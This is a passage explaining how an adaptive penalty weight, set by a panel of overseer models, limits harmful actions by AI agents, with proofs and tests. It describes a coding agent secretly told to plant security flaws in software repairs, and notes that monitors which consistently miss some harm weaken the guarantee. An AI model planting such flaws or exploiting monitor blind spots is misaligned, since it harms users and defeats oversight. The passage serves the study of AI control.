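In the original situation, the detour is best when the weight is between 1/8 and 4, so a weight of about 0.7 leaves the most room for proportional error, nearly sixfold in each direction. That weight would also keep the robot on the detour in all four situations. When the useful range is as narrow as 3.33 to 4, no weight leaves much room for error.

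Changing the reward scale also moves every switch point, as in the example with euros and cents. If a team doubles the task reward but keeps the old penalty weight, it halves the penalty relative to the reward.

### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that responds to what happens. Their method builds on attainable utility preservation, but the penalty comes from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models or simple rules. Each overseer scores the actions the agent is considering and also a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's. The program then takes the action with the highest value of

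agent's own score − λ × penalty

and updates the weight λ after seeing the outcome:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss runs from 0 for a harmless outcome to 1 for the worst, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment to the weight. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore stays level on average when one action in 20 does harm.

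Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − starting λ)/η + 1) / n

where λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. The proof holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. With the same settings, a starting weight of 0 and λ* at 2, the limit is 26 per cent after 100 actions and 7.1 per cent after 1,000. The early allowance can be real harm. In the worst case, the agent does harm 22 times in a row before the weight passes 2. Starting at λ* avoids this, at the price of an idle agent in the beginning.

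The guarantee requires a baseline action that never does harm and a penalty above zero for every other action. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the program must observe each loss exactly and immediately. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay in observing losses, or random errors that average to zero, adds a term that shrinks with time. Errors that all go in the same direction can add a lasting one, so a monitor that consistently misses some kind of harm permanently weakens the guarantee.

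The overseers' accuracy affects how high the weight must go. If a harmful action is worth at most B more to the agent than the baseline, and accurate overseers would give it a penalty of at least k, a weight of B/k is enough to stop it. When the overseers' errors add up to as much as e, the safe weight can rise to

B / (k − 2e)

With B at 1 and k at 0.5, this is 2 for perfect overseers, 3.3 when e is 0.1, and 10 when e is 0.2. Once e reaches 0.25, the formula gives no safe weight.

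The method cannot find a plan that the agent would not choose at any weight. In the example with the safe plan and the harmful one, the weight would hover around 5. The agent would carry out the harmful plan about one time in 20 and do nothing the rest of the time, which would meet a 5 per cent target without using the safe plan.

### Tests on software repairs and text adventures

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software faults. A coding agent wrote three repairs for each fault, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough repair. Ten weaker models acted as overseers, each seeing only a few files. The least thorough repair was the baseline.

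| Rule for choosing a repair | Repairs with a planted flaw | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate stayed close to or below the target, but the benefit was small. Compared with always using the baseline, setting a 5 per cent target solved seven more faults but let through 15 flawed repairs. The agent never planted a flaw in the medium-effort repair, so a rule that always chose that repair would have let through no flaws. The comparison leaves this rule out, though a designer could not have known in advance that it was safe.

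The other main test used two text adventure games in which the player can lie, steal or hurt people. With a target of 10 per cent, the violation rate was 10.9 per cent in one game and 8.2 per cent in the other, compared with 21.5 and 30 per cent without a penalty. The weight peaked at an average of 0.57 in the first game and 0.76 in the second, so the same target required different levels of caution.

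### A fixed weight through summer and winter

To compare an adjustable weight with a fixed one, Overman and Bayati built a gridworld in which an agent crosses a board with animals on it. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and a step counts as harmful if it hurts any of them. A fixed weight of 0.2 and an adjustable weight with a target of 22.5 per cent led to almost the same rate of harmful steps, 22.5 and 22.9 per cent. The agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward, 70 compared with 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

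The two agents also crossed identical boards for 70 steps in each season:

| | Animals harmed | Longest wait | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed weight | 88 | 24 steps | 34 |
| Summer, adjustable weight | 61 | 14 steps | 24 |
| Winter, fixed weight | 19 | 33 steps | 19 |
| Winter, adjustable weight | 55 | 12 steps | 36 |

The adjustable agent harmed fewer animals in summer but nearly three times as many in winter, and slightly more over both seasons (116 compared with 107). Overman and Bayati consider the extra harm in winter a reasonable trade for more exploration. The extra harm also results from the update rule, which lowers the weight whenever harm is rarer than the target. The agent therefore does about as much harm as the target allows, even in a season when it could easily do less.

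The rule also counts a step that harms one animal the same as a step that harms ten. A designer could make the loss larger for more severe harm, but the guarantee would still cover only the average. A target of 1 per cent allows 100 harmful actions in 10,000, and any one of them could be a disaster. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes and recommend separate checks on individual actions to guard against them.
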